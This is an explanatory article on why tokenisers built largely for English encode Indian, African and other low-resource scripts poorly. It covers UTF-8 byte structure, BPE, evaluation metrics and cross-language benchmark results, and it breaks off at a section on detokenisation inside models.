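# Why English-trained language models represent low-resource scripts poorly, and whether specialist training corrects it

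## How text in different scripts reaches a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Its developers train it by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until it gives high probability to what actually comes next in a very large collection of writing. The model works on tokens, which may be words, parts of words, single characters or single bytes. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into these tokens first. Developers fix the tokeniser before training starts and normally use the same one for every language.

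Most well-known language models learned largely from English, and they tend to do worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. Odia and Kannada are low-resource languages, although each has tens of millions of speakers in India. Researchers have tried to close the gap with specialists, which are models or parts of models trained on a single language or script. Whether a specialist can help depends on what causes the poor results. One possible cause is the form in which text reaches the model.

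### Unfamiliar languages and unfamiliar scripts

A script is a writing system, and several languages can share one. Devanagari serves Hindi, Marathi and Nepali, and the Bengali script serves Bengali and Assamese, as Pramod (2026) notes in *Efficiency Measured in English*, an audit of tokenisers on Indian scripts. A language can also have more than one script. People write Tamasheq, a Berber language of the Sahara, in Tifinagh and in Latin letters.

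In machine learning, input is out-of-distribution when it is rare or absent in a model's training data. For a model trained mostly on English, Welsh is out-of-distribution as a language, but its script is not. Welsh uses English letters apart from a few circumflexed vowels such as ŵ and ŷ, so the model receives unfamiliar words made of familiar letters. Yoruba, spoken in Nigeria and Benin, also uses the Latin script, with dots under some letters (ẹ, ọ, ṣ) and accents that mark tone. Those marked letters are rare in English text, so Yoruba falls between Welsh and languages such as Odia and Kannada, whose characters are unfamiliar to the model.

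The same sentence in the same language can need more tokens in one script than in another. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) ran ten tokenisers on FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 written languages. Switching from Tifinagh to Latin letters greatly reduced the number of tokens needed for Tamasheq, the sharpest such drop they observed.

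### From characters to bytes

Unicode, the international standard for digital text, gives every character a number called a code point, written in hexadecimal after "U+". *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) specifies UTF-8, an encoding that turns each code point into one to four bytes. A byte is eight bits, or two hexadecimal digits. Unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation take one byte each. Other code points up to U+07FF take two, including those for à, Greek, Cyrillic and most Arabic. Code points from U+0800 to U+FFFF take three, including those for all the Indian scripts and Yoruba's ọ (U+1ECD). A tone accent over the ọ adds two more bytes.

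A three-byte character follows the pattern 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx. The fixed bits show whether each byte begins or continues a character, and the sixteen x bits hold the code point. The Unicode standard explains that a consonant letter in South Asian scripts normally carries a built-in vowel, usually "a", which a sign called the virama removes. The word ಕನ್ನಡ ("Kannada") therefore consists of the five code points ka, na, virama, na and ḍa.

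| Character | Code point | Sixteen bits, split 4 + 6 + 6 | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ಕ (ka) | U+0C95 | 0000 110010 010101 | E0 B2 95 |
| ನ (na) | U+0CA8 | 0000 110010 101000 | E0 B2 A8 |
| ್ (virama) | U+0CCD | 0000 110011 001101 | E0 B3 8D |
| ನ (na) | U+0CA8 | 0000 110010 101000 | E0 B2 A8 |
| ಡ (ḍa) | U+0CA1 | 0000 110010 100001 | E0 B2 A1 |

The word "Kannada" takes fifteen bytes in UTF-8 when written in Kannada script (ಕನ್ನಡ), and seven in Latin letters. Unicode places all Kannada characters between U+0C80 and U+0CFF, so the first of each character's three bytes is always E0 and the second is always B2 or B3. Only seven of the 24 bits vary between characters, and six of those are in the third byte.

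In UTF-8, the opening byte E0 is not unique to Kannada. Every Odia character starts with E0 AC or E0 AD, every Tamil one with E0 AE or E0 AF, and every Thai one with E0 B8 or E0 B9. In *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, Land and Arnett (2025) object to UTF-8 as model input partly because unrelated scripts share opening bytes as a result of the order in which Unicode happened to assign its numbers. They also measured the average number of bytes per character in running text, which is 1.01 for English, 1.32 for Vietnamese (Latin letters with many accents) and 2.51 for Hindi, where spaces and punctuation bring the average below three.

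### How a tokeniser builds its vocabulary

Feeding a model single bytes produces very long sequences, so most tokenisers group bytes into larger tokens. The most common method is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which learns its groups from a training text. It starts with a vocabulary of basic symbols, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

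Churchill and Skiena illustrate this with the string "she_shakes_shoes", which has sixteen characters and seven distinct symbols. The most common pair, "s h", occurs three times, so the first merge creates "sh". "_ sh" and "e s" then each occur twice, and two more merges create "_sh" and "es". After that, no pair occurs more than once. The string is now nine tokens long, and the vocabulary has ten entries.

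Each merge joins the most frequent adjacent pair in the whole training text. Starting from bytes, " the" with its leading space takes three merges to become one token, and its pairs are among the most common in English text. The word ಕನ್ನಡ takes ten merges, of which two join the byte E0 with B2 and with B3, four complete the four distinct characters, and four join the characters into a word. If Kannada makes up a tiny fraction of the text, nearly all its pairs are less frequent than those in English word endings and computer code, so the vocabulary fills up before they are merged.

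The tokeniser's own training text matters here, and it need not match the model's. The Wikipedia data for Meta's LLaMA covered twenty languages, all in Latin or Cyrillic script, and Llama 2 reused LLaMA's tokeniser, according to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), which estimates a tokeniser's training mixture from the order of its merges. For Llama 3, Meta took the 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokeniser and added 27,744. The paper estimates that the text used to learn the added merges was 48.5% non-English and 30.2% code.

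A tokenizer can give more of its vocabulary to other languages without needing more tokens for English. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a vocabulary the same size as GPT-4o's, built from text in about 200 languages, that needs fewer tokens for English and for 161 of 204 languages. Some of that gain presumably comes from its other new feature, tokens that span several words, rather than from the language mix.

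The number of tokens a script needs also depends on how the tokeniser splits text before merging. Most tokenisers split it into chunks with a hand-written pattern, and merges cannot cross the splits. Land and Arnett trained two byte-based tokenisers on the same multilingual text with the same number of merges, one with GPT-4's pattern and one with GPT-4o's. Hindi needed 0.51 tokens per character with the first and 0.32 with the second, because GPT-4's pattern breaks words at vowel signs and similar marks. Kannada has marks of the same kind, including the virama, and training the tokeniser on more Kannada text would not remove those breaks.

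### Text that the vocabulary does not cover

Tokenisers treat uncovered text in three main ways, and the differences matter for any attempt at repair.

*Byte-level BPE* starts from the 256 possible byte values, so it can encode any text. OpenAI's GPT tokenisers and Llama 3's work this way. They split text in a script with few merges into single bytes and fragments of characters. With no relevant merges, ಕನ್ನಡ becomes fifteen tokens, or eleven if the only relevant merge joins the bytes E0 and B2. Merges can also cross character boundaries. Land and Arnett counted 874 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that mix whole characters with parts of others.

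*Byte fallback* is a feature of SentencePiece, a tokeniser library that Llama 2 used. In SentencePiece, BPE starts from characters. Unicode has about 150,000 of them, too many to include, so developers keep the most common ones and the tokeniser represents every other character as its separate UTF-8 bytes. BPE never merges these bytes, so a Kannada character outside the vocabulary always takes three tokens, however often it appears.

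The third treatment is the *unknown-word token*. Google's multilingual BERT (mBERT), an older model, replaces any word it cannot build from its vocabulary with a single "unknown" marker. Two different Odia words can therefore become the same token, and later layers of the model cannot distinguish them. Pramod found that this marker made up 87.9% of the tokens mBERT's tokeniser produced on Odia.

Byte fallback preserves the text, and a model could in principle learn to read the bytes, but it also hides a tokeniser's poor coverage of a script. Engineers commonly check a tokeniser by counting unknown-word tokens, and a tokeniser with byte fallback produces none. On Odia text, TinyLlama, a small open model with Llama 2's tokeniser, has an unknown-word rate of 0.0%, although 93.6% of its tokens are raw bytes.

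### From tokens to predictions

The model holds a table with one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. It looks up the embedding of each token in the text and passes the sequence through a stack of layers, sixteen in Llama 3.2 1B. Each layer computes a new vector for every position, called a hidden state, by combining the position's previous vector with information from earlier positions. The model then compares the last hidden state with the vocabulary's embeddings to get a score for each possible next token, and converts the scores into probabilities.

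An English word with its own token starts out as a vector that training has shaped for that word. ಕನ್ನಡ, split into raw bytes, starts out as fifteen vectors, ten of which are the embeddings of the bytes E0, B2 and B3. None of the fifteen represents a letter, so the early layers have to combine them into a representation of the word, a process researchers call detokenisation.

### Measuring how well a model predicts

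Take a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, which contains $b$ bytes and $w$ words. The standard measures are:

$$\text{loss } L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}) \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{n}{b}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2} \qquad \text{fertility} = \frac{n}{w}$$

Loss is the average surprise per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens. Bits per byte (BPB) divides the total surprise by the length of the original text in bytes. Fertility is the number of tokens the tokeniser produces per word, so it measures only the tokeniser.

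Perplexity is measured per token, so it is not comparable between models that split text into different tokens. A model that has learned only which 92 characters the Kannada block contains, and assigns them equal probability, has a loss of $\log_2 92$, or about 6.5 bits, per character. With one token per character, its perplexity is 92. If the tokeniser splits each character into three bytes, the same 6.5 bits are spread over three tokens and the perplexity falls to the cube root of 92, about 4.5, although the model has learned nothing more. The average falls because a third of the predictions are of the byte E0, which is certain, and another third are a choice between two bytes, B2 and B3.

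*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested GPT-2, an English model from 2019, on the FLORES sentences. Its perplexity was 49.77 on English and 9.45 on Russian, as if it were far better at Russian. But on a separate grammar test, it chose the correct sentence 97% of the time in English and 43% in Russian, where guessing would give 50%. Total loss per sentence, 99 for English and 249 for Russian, also ranks English as the better language. Dividing these totals by the loss per token gives roughly 25 tokens per sentence in English and 110 in Russian, so perplexity is lower in Russian because the loss is averaged over many more tokens.

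Bits per byte (BPB) removes the effect of how the tokeniser cuts the text. In the imaginary Kannada case, it is about 2.2 however the text is cut. But BPB does not make languages comparable. A model that picks evenly among the 26 English letters and the space scores about 4.75. It has learned as little as the Kannada model, but its score is more than twice as bad because each Kannada character takes three bytes. The bias can also work against a three-byte script. Chinese characters take three bytes too, but each carries so much meaning that a Chinese sentence is short even in bytes, and its BPB comes out high.

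The fairer measure across languages is bits per sentence on parallel text, the total surprise $nL/\ln 2$ over sentences that translate one another. It holds the content fixed and does not divide by any unit of writing. *Apples to Apples?* compared the measures on 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. Languages with higher byte counts had lower BPB (a rank correlation of −0.94), and those with higher token counts had lower perplexity (−0.93). Loss per sentence had no significant correlation with bytes, characters or tokens. This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because with only ten languages even a correlation of −0.38 with character count was not significant. None of the ten languages was Indian. The measure also needs good translations and several hundred sentences before the rankings settle, and it assumes that languages pack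 similar amounts of information into a translated sentence. It still seems clearly the best measure available.

Bits per byte (BPB) is still valid for comparing two models on the same text in one language, because the byte count is the same for both. Most tests of a proposed fix compare models this way.

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is hard to compare across languages. Kannada attaches many endings to its stems, so one word can express what takes several in English, and Chinese and Thai do not put spaces between words. Researchers therefore also report the tokenisation premium, the number of tokens for a sentence divided by the number for its English translation. Both figures can mislead where a tokeniser uses unknown-word tokens. mBERT's fertility on Odia is a seemingly excellent 1.10 because its tokeniser replaces nearly every word with a single unknown-word token.

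### What "trained mostly on English" means

Few developers publish the language make-up of their training data, but two older models are reasonably well documented. GPT-3's training data was 92.65% English, 0.01% Hindi and less than 0.01% Bengali, according to figures collected in *All Languages Matter* (2023). Llama 2's was 89.70% English, and another 8.38% was text with no identified language, which was partly computer code. German came next, at 0.17%. Meta's table of Llama 2's languages lists only the 27 above 0.005% (*MEXA*, 2024), and Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, is not among them (*Do You Know About My Nation?*, 2025).

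The web itself is much less English than this. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, put English at 43.0% of a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To estimate the English share of newer models' training data, they let each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counted the languages, assuming that a model's spontaneous output resembles its training data. For Llama 2, whose language shares are known, the method ranked languages in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80). It gives 92.3% English for Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, whose remainder is almost all Chinese. These figures are rough, and they are of little use for languages with shares near zero. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes that Meta disclosed a total of 8% multilingual data for Llama 3.1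 but no full breakdown by language.

### Two possible causes, and two tests of a repair

A model could perform poorly in Kannada because the text is poorly encoded, reaching the model as long strings of uninformative bytes. It could also have seen too little Kannada in training to perform well with any encoding. In the first case, a better vocabulary should help even with the same training text, while in the second, more text should help even with the old vocabulary.

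It is hard to tell from released models whether poor representation comes from the tokeniser or from the model's training data, because a script that is rare on the web is rare in the training text of both. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) rightly treat the two amounts of text separately, but even in their controlled study of 31 languages they could not separate the effect of the writing system from that of the amount of data. The causes also reinforce each other. Developers usually budget training in tokens, so a language that needs three times as many tokens per sentence gets a third as many sentences from the same budget.

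Pramod argues that vocabulary is the limiting factor for Indian scripts. The audit shows that the encoding is very bad and that a smaller model with an Indian vocabulary avoids the problem. But it measured only tokenisers and ran no model on any task, so it doesn't show how much of the poor performance comes from the encoding. Welsh, by comparison, has tolerable encoding but scarce data, so a model's weakness in Welsh should come mostly from the lack of data.

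Any proposed repair should improve the target language without making the others worse. Takase and Honda's results include Llama-3.1-Swallow, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers trained further on Japanese. On school mathematics problems with worked examples in English, its Japanese score rose from 58.8% to 66.4%, while its English score slipped from 80.0% to 76.8%, a difference of eight problems out of 250. Telugu fell much further, from 54.0% to 36.0%, and Bengali fell from 58.4% to 45.2%. Testing only Japanese and English would have missed these larger losses. The developers also gave the model fresh instruction training, so the Japanese text may not have caused all of the decline.

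## Surveys of existing tokenisers and models

Some surveys count tokens to measure how well a published vocabulary fits a script, which requires no training and can be done on a laptop. Others ask trained models the same questions in many languages and compare the scores. Both approaches find very large differences between languages.

### Indian scripts in a small open model

The October 2026 audit by Pramod covers nine scripts of Indian origin, plus Latin and Perso-Arabic. Its text is a collection of 131,044 sentences, made by machine-translating one set of sentences into many languages. Pramod ran 400 sentences per script through the tokenisers of TinyLlama, mBERT and MuRIL, a Google model with a vocabulary for Indian languages. The table gives the results for seven scripts.

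| Script | Share of its characters in TinyLlama's vocabulary | TinyLlama, tokens per word | Raw bytes among those tokens | Words that fit in 2,048 tokens | MuRIL, tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 50% | 1.34 | 0.0% | 1,528 | 1.23 |
| Devanagari | 30% | 6.67 | 9.6% | 307 | 1.40 |
| Tamil | 26% | 11.32 | 19.7% | 181 | 1.69 |
| Malayalam | 28% | 11.79 | 18.1% | 174 | 2.26 |
| Odia | 0% | 18.02 | 93.6% | 114 | 1.59 |
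| Telugu | 1% | 21.04 | 91.2% | 97 | 2.02 |
| Kannada | 2% | 22.60 | 89.4% | 91 | 1.75 |

TinyLlama's tokeniser splits Odia text almost entirely into raw bytes. An Odia word in this text averages 18.1 bytes, so a tokeniser with no Odia characters in its vocabulary should produce about 18.1 tokens per word, and TinyLlama's produces 18.02. The few tokens that are not raw bytes are spaces, digits and punctuation. For Telugu, Gujarati, Kannada and Gurmukhi (the script of Punjabi in India), the token count is between 85% and 95% of the byte count.

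The problem is different for Tamil and Malayalam. TinyLlama's vocabulary contains enough of their letters that fewer than a fifth of the tokens are raw bytes. But it seems to contain few longer pieces, so a word still takes more than eleven tokens, presumably mostly single letters. Counting only raw bytes would miss most of the problem in these two scripts. Coverage doesn't follow the number of speakers, since Telugu has more speakers than Tamil or Malayalam.

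The scripts themselves do not make such counts unavoidable. MuRIL's tokeniser produces between 1.23 and 2.26 tokens per word on all eleven, with no unknown-word tokens. mBERT's produces between 2.70 and 5.22 on the Indian scripts, excluding Odia, for which unknown-word tokens make its count misleadingly low.

*Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) compared three tokenisers on 1,997 parallel sentences and found that 90% of LLaMA's tokens on Telugu were raw bytes. This is close to the 91.2% that Pramod's audit found for TinyLlama, which inherited LLaMA's vocabulary.

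But the audit's ratios are per word, which exaggerates the difference for languages with long words. The exaggeration can be estimated for Telugu. Mistral 7B's tokeniser needs 34.9% fewer tokens than LLaMA's on the parallel sentences, and Churchill and Skiena put Mistral's Telugu premium at 7.38 tokens for each English one. LLaMA's premium should then be about 11, compared with the audit's per-word ratio of 15.7. The estimate is rough because it combines two different test texts, but a factor of eleven is still very bad.

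### Larger and newer vocabularies

TinyLlama's vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and follows the design of the first LLaMA, released in 2023. Researchers already knew by then that uneven tokenisation across languages was a general problem. Petrov and colleagues reported that year that the same content could take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another, and most later audits cite this result as their starting point. Many developers have since moved to vocabularies of 100,000 to 260,000 entries.

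A larger vocabulary helps a script only if the developer gives that script some of the new entries. Qwen3 has about 152,000 entries, nearly five times as many as TinyLlama. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3's tokeniser on 111 languages using SIB-200, a set of parallel sentences labelled by topic. Odia needs about ten times as many tokens as English, and Hindi more than four times as many, although the sentences have similar numbers of characters. Alibaba lists Odia and Burmese among the languages Qwen3 supports, yet both fare worse than Amharic and Māori, which it doesn't list. Mehta and colleagues found that a language's script predicted its token count better than its level of resources did. Hindi, for example, is well resourced but does far worse than many poorly resourced languages in Latin script.

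The extra entries in Alibaba's vocabularies went mostly to other languages. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* compared the older Qwen2.5 with the better of LLaMA and Mistral for each language. Qwen2.5 needed 38% to 58% fewer tokens for Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but only 3% to 11% fewer for the other ten languages, four of which are Indian. In those four Indian languages, Qwen2.5 still encodes about one character per token, compared with 4.7 in English.

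Google's Gemma-3-1B averages 2.92 tokens per word on eleven languages in scripts of the Indian family, while the much larger Qwen3-8B averages 9.84, according to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026).

Gubler (2026) makes the same point about allocation in *Tokka-Bench*, which compares seven tokenisers across 100 languages. Gemma 3, with 262,000 vocabulary entries, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 200,000, average almost the same number of bytes per token (4.30 and 4.25). Kimi K2, a Chinese model with 164,000 entries, averages only 3.19 because so many of its entries are Chinese. In Hindi, Gemma 3 averages 9.3 bytes per token, about five and a half times as many as GPT-2, while its gain over GPT-2 in English is less than 10%.

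The ten vocabularies that Churchill and Skiena compared show progress over time most clearly. The table gives the tokenisation premiums of four.

| Language (script) | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2022 | Llama 3, 2024 | GPT-4o, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese (Latin) | 4.60 | 2.47 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 7.51 | 4.83 | 2.56 | 1.59 |
| Bengali (Bengali) | 9.70 | 5.89 | 5.85 | 1.72 |
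| Telugu (Telugu) | 13.18 | 8.44 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Shan (Burmese) | 19.09 | 15.33 | 15.13 | 8.10 |

GPT-4o's vocabulary brought the large Indian languages close to Vietnamese, but it helped much less with Shan, a language of Myanmar with a few million speakers. Llama 3 improved greatly on Hindi but hardly at all on Bengali or Telugu. This fits with how Meta built its vocabulary, by adding entries to OpenAI's older one.

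Some of the other figures in the comparison are misleading. T5, a Google model from 2019, appears to encode Chinese with 0.29 tokens for each English one, but this low figure almost certainly comes from unknown-word tokens, as in mBERT's result on Odia. Churchill and Skiena suggest that T5's vocabulary must include many Chinese characters, but their own breakdown shows that it contains only ten characters of three bytes, the length of almost every Chinese character in UTF-8. mBERT's figures of 0.49 on Shan and 0.71 on Amharic look like the same error. Churchill and Skiena also plot each language's average over all ten tokenisers against its number of speakers. Among smaller languages, those in Latin scripts have low averages and those in other scripts have high ones. The misleading figures lower the averages for non-Latin scripts, so the true gap is probably wider.

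Vocabularies in use in 2026 vary as much as the older ones did. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) ran eleven tokenisers on parallel text in 19 African languages. GPT-5, which has the same vocabulary as GPT-4o, needs 7.36 times as many tokens per word for Amharic as for English, while Google's Gemma 4 needs 2.47 times as many. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta cut the average for Amharic and Tigrinya, both in the Ethiopic script, from 9.26 to 3.24, while the average for African languages in Latin script fell only from 2.22 to 2.00. For N'Ko, a West African script, nearly all the tokenisers are between 8.6 and 8.9. The exception is Qwen3, which does very badly on Odia but is the best of the eleven on N'Ko, at 5.96.

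Tokenisers designed to serve Indian languages can do better still. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a vocabulary that uses 2.34 tokens per Kannada word, compared with 3.86 for the tokeniser it extends. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* reports token counts relative to GPT-4o's. The median over 25 languages of India is 1.62 for Llama 3, 0.90 for Gemma 3, 0.79 for BLOOM, an older multilingual model, and 0.65 to 0.77 for the new tokenisers. Their developers also found that at a fixed vocabulary size, fewer tokens for one language meant more for another. One version used fewer tokens than GPT-4o on 185 of the 204 languages, but this somewhat raised the token counts for the Indian ones. Beating GPT-4o on 203 languages required a vocabulary of 524,288 entries, more than two and a half times as large as that version's.

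Newer tokenisers don't always produce fewer tokens. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) reports that the tokeniser in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and later models produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than earlier Claude models did. Across the official languages of the European Union, the paper found that it produced 50% more tokens on average than the median model. The excess was 11% for Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic, and 92% for German, so the extra tokens did not fall mainly on unfamiliar scripts.

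The widest survey is Fukui's *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), which starts from a database of 300 writing systems, living and extinct. Fukui found translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the Bible for 45 of them, and ran these through the tokenisers of GPT-4o, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Microsoft's Phi-4. The survey measures tokens per visible character, counting a consonant with its vowel sign as one character. The median script needs 8.6 times as many tokens per character as English, and Limbu, a script of the eastern Himalaya, needs 31.7 times as many. These figures are not comparable with ratios of tokens per sentence, because a character in one script can carry much more information than an English letter.

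Fukui also classes 124 scripts as ones that all four tokenisers reduce to bytes. Fukui assigned 99 of them to this class by definition, because they have no Unicode characters and so no ordinary digital text exists in them. Of the other 182 scripts in the analysis, all four tokenisers reduce 25 to bytes.

### What the extra tokens cost

A model can attend to only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. TinyLlama's window is 2,048 tokens, which holds about 1,528 English words (several pages) at 1.34 tokens per word, but only about 91 Kannada words (perhaps one paragraph) at 22.60 tokens per word. Some of this difference arises because Kannada words are longer. The window holds about 97 Telugu words, but the estimated premium of 11 for Telugu implies that they carry as much content as about 140 English words.

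Current models have much larger windows, so losing a few pages matters less. With GPT-5's tokeniser, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words or 14,000 Amharic ones by Somide's count. Churchill and Skiena's premium of 5.91 for the same vocabulary is fairer because it is measured per sentence. By that measure, the window holds Amharic text equivalent to nearly 18,000 English words, which is enough for most conversations but restrictive for an assistant that has to search long documents.

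A larger context window does not remove the extra cost. Companies charge for access to their models by the token, and a model writes its answer one token at a time, so an Amharic answer takes longer and costs more than an English one with the same content. Somide calculates that a service handling a million queries a month through GPT-5, with a thousand words in and a thousand words out per query, would pay about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. The calculation overstates the Amharic bill because it multiplies the tokens in an Amharic word by the number of words in the English text. Using the premium per sentence instead gives about $1.08 million, still nearly six times the English bill.

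Memory use also grows with the number of tokens. Pramod calculates that TinyLlama stores about 22 kilobytes for every token in its context, so processing 32 thirty-word sentences at once takes 52 megabytes in English and 490 in Kannada. Developers often recommend small models to groups with cheap hardware, but usually measure memory use on short English inputs.

### Scores by language and script

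Researchers test how well models answer questions separately from these counts, using tests that exist in the same form in many languages. Belebele contains multiple-choice questions about short passages in 122 language varieties. SIB-200 has models identify which of seven topics a sentence is about, in 205 varieties. AfriXNLI has them judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, in 16 African languages, English and French.

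*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) ran all three tests in full on three recent models. Jev is a commercial model that chooses among fixed options and writes no text. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B are open models with about 28 billion and 8 billion weights. All three models had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

| Average accuracy over all languages | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Guessing |
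|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 86.7% | 77.8% | 68.4% | 25% |
| SIB-200 | 81.5% | 80.0% | 76.1% | 14% |
| AfriXNLI | 64.0% | 63.6% | 51.5% | 33% |

Jev scores far below its average in some languages. On Belebele, it scores 97.2% in English and at least 90% in 71 of the 122 varieties, but below 70% in ten, with a low of 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. On AfriXNLI, it scores 90.5% in English, while its scores in the African languages range from 70.3% down to 33.8%, which is no better than guessing. Languages with low scores on Belebele also tend to have low scores on SIB-200 (a rank correlation of 0.69), so the weakness depends more on the language than on the test.

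For strong general-purpose models, the gap depends heavily on the task. *DeepSEA* (2026) tested twelve Southeast Asian languages, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao, each of which has its own script. Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored above 92% in mathematics and above 83% in science in all twelve, which is close to parity. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from the same company, did well in the larger languages but much worse in the smaller ones. Its lowest scores in question answering and summarising were in Burmese, Khmer and Lao, but it also dropped to 68.8% in mathematics in Ilocano, a Philippine language written in Latin script.

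Writing in a language is harder than choosing an answer in it. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translate a text through a series of languages and back, and a judge scores the result out of 100. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 93.0 on series of well-resourced languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model on the low-resource series, the open Qwen3.5-397B, scored 64.4. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8. A strong model that has to produce text probably loses about 14 points on low-resource languages. Gemini-3-Flash belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line, so the strongest models may lose less.

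The gaps are much larger in small open models, which can barely do the task in some languages. *Kakugo* (2026) reports a small model's scores before further training on particular languages. On SIB-200, the model scored 85.6% in Bengali, 63.2% in Lao and 26.4% in Amharic. Its Bengali score was the same as its score in Galician, a relative of Portuguese written in Latin script. On Belebele, it scored 30.9% in Lao. On Global-MMLU, a translated set of four-option exam questions, it scored 33.8% in Kyrgyz and 30.4% in Sinhala, where guessing would give 25%.

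### Do languages with more tokens score lower?

If poor encoding were the main cause of low scores, the languages with the highest token counts should have the lowest accuracy. Two studies of African languages tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, took ten models, mostly from 2024, and five subjects from AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions in 16 African languages. For each of the 50 combinations of model and subject, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against tokens per word. All 50 lines slope downwards, 24 of them significantly, and 12 remain significant after correction for the number of tests. In the steepest, for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, accuracy falls by 18.5 percentage points for each extra token per word. The agreement between the lines is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 50 use the same few languages.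 Lundin and colleagues also note that tokens per word is confounded with the amount of training data, and that they do not separate the two.

For 15 languages, Somide compared GPT-4o's token premium with its average score on three African benchmarks, and found no relationship (correlation 0.04). Amharic has by far the highest premium, 7.36, and scores 59.3%. Wolof, which is in Latin script, has a premium of only 1.52 and scores 37.0%. Swahili has almost the same premium as Wolof but scores 74.4%. Somide concludes that the amount of training data determines accuracy, and that builders can choose a tokeniser on cost without losing quality.

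That conclusion is too strong. With 15 languages, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and Amharic was the only language not written in Latin script. The Wolof result shows that a good encoding doesn't make up for very little data, but the comparison provides almost no evidence of how much a better encoding would improve the Amharic score.

The two results may also conflict less than they appear to. Lundin and colleagues included GPT-4o, and only one of its five slopes was significant, even before correction. Their published statistics also imply that each line was fitted to 17 points, one more than the number of African languages. If the extra point is English or French, its few tokens per word and high score would have tilted every line downwards.

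A more informative comparison in the same study is between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which use the same tokeniser, although R1 had extensive training in reasoning. V3 averaged 54.0% in the African languages and R1 67.1%, while their English scores were almost equal at 88.4% and 90.0%. The gap between English and the African languages was therefore about a third smaller in R1, with no change to the encoding. Poor encoding may still account for some of the remaining gap.

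Scripts with bad encodings nearly always have little text, so the effects of the two are very hard to separate. Fukui tried to predict how many tokens per character each of the 45 scripts needs. The number of speakers alone explained 43% of the variation, and adding the amount of text on the web raised this to 79%. Fukui also traces the shortage of text to imperial conquest, but the more conservative interval for that causal chain includes zero.

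Even a widely spoken language can have both problems. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) reports that Bengali has more than 240 million native speakers but makes up less than 0.5% of the web. It puts the ratio of English to Bengali training text at 67 to 1, although this compares two different collections and gives only the order of magnitude. OpenAI cut the Bengali premium from 9.70 in GPT-2 to 1.72 in GPT-4o. It also trained GPT-4o on far more text, so an improvement in Bengali scores would not show which change was responsible.

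The lowest-ranked languages suggest that scarce data and unfamiliar scripts both lower performance. Among the languages common to Belebele and SIB-200, Deußer and colleagues found that the weakest were low-resource languages in Latin script, so a familiar script does not make up for a lack of data. The lowest topic scores, however, were in languages written in Ol Chiki, N'Ko and Tifinagh. Jev got 19.6% on Santali in Ol Chiki, barely above chance. Those languages have both unfamiliar scripts and very little text, so the script may lower scores further, or their data may be even scarcer.

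*Skill Issue* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of test, comparing models in interactive play across eight languages. Data quantity and script each explained part of the ranking, and the rest varied from model to model. Of the three models tested on Global-MMLU, Gemma had the lowest average and the smallest spread between languages, while Qwen had the highest average and the largest spread. Developers' choices evidently matter too. A survey of finished models cannot hold those choices constant, and doing so requires training models that differ only in their encoding or only in their data.

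## What happens to fragmented text inside a model

Researchers can study detokenisation, the combining of a word's tokens in a model's early layers, by reading and changing the hidden states of open models. This gives evidence about encoding that token counts and test scores can't provide. Most of the detailed experiments used English words.

### How the pieces of a word combine

Each layer of a model has two parts, and both add their output to the existing vector at each position. The first part, attention, brings in information from earlier positions through several heads that work in parallel, each weighting those positions in its own way. The second part, a feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Information about a word's earlier pieces can therefore reach its last piece only through attention.

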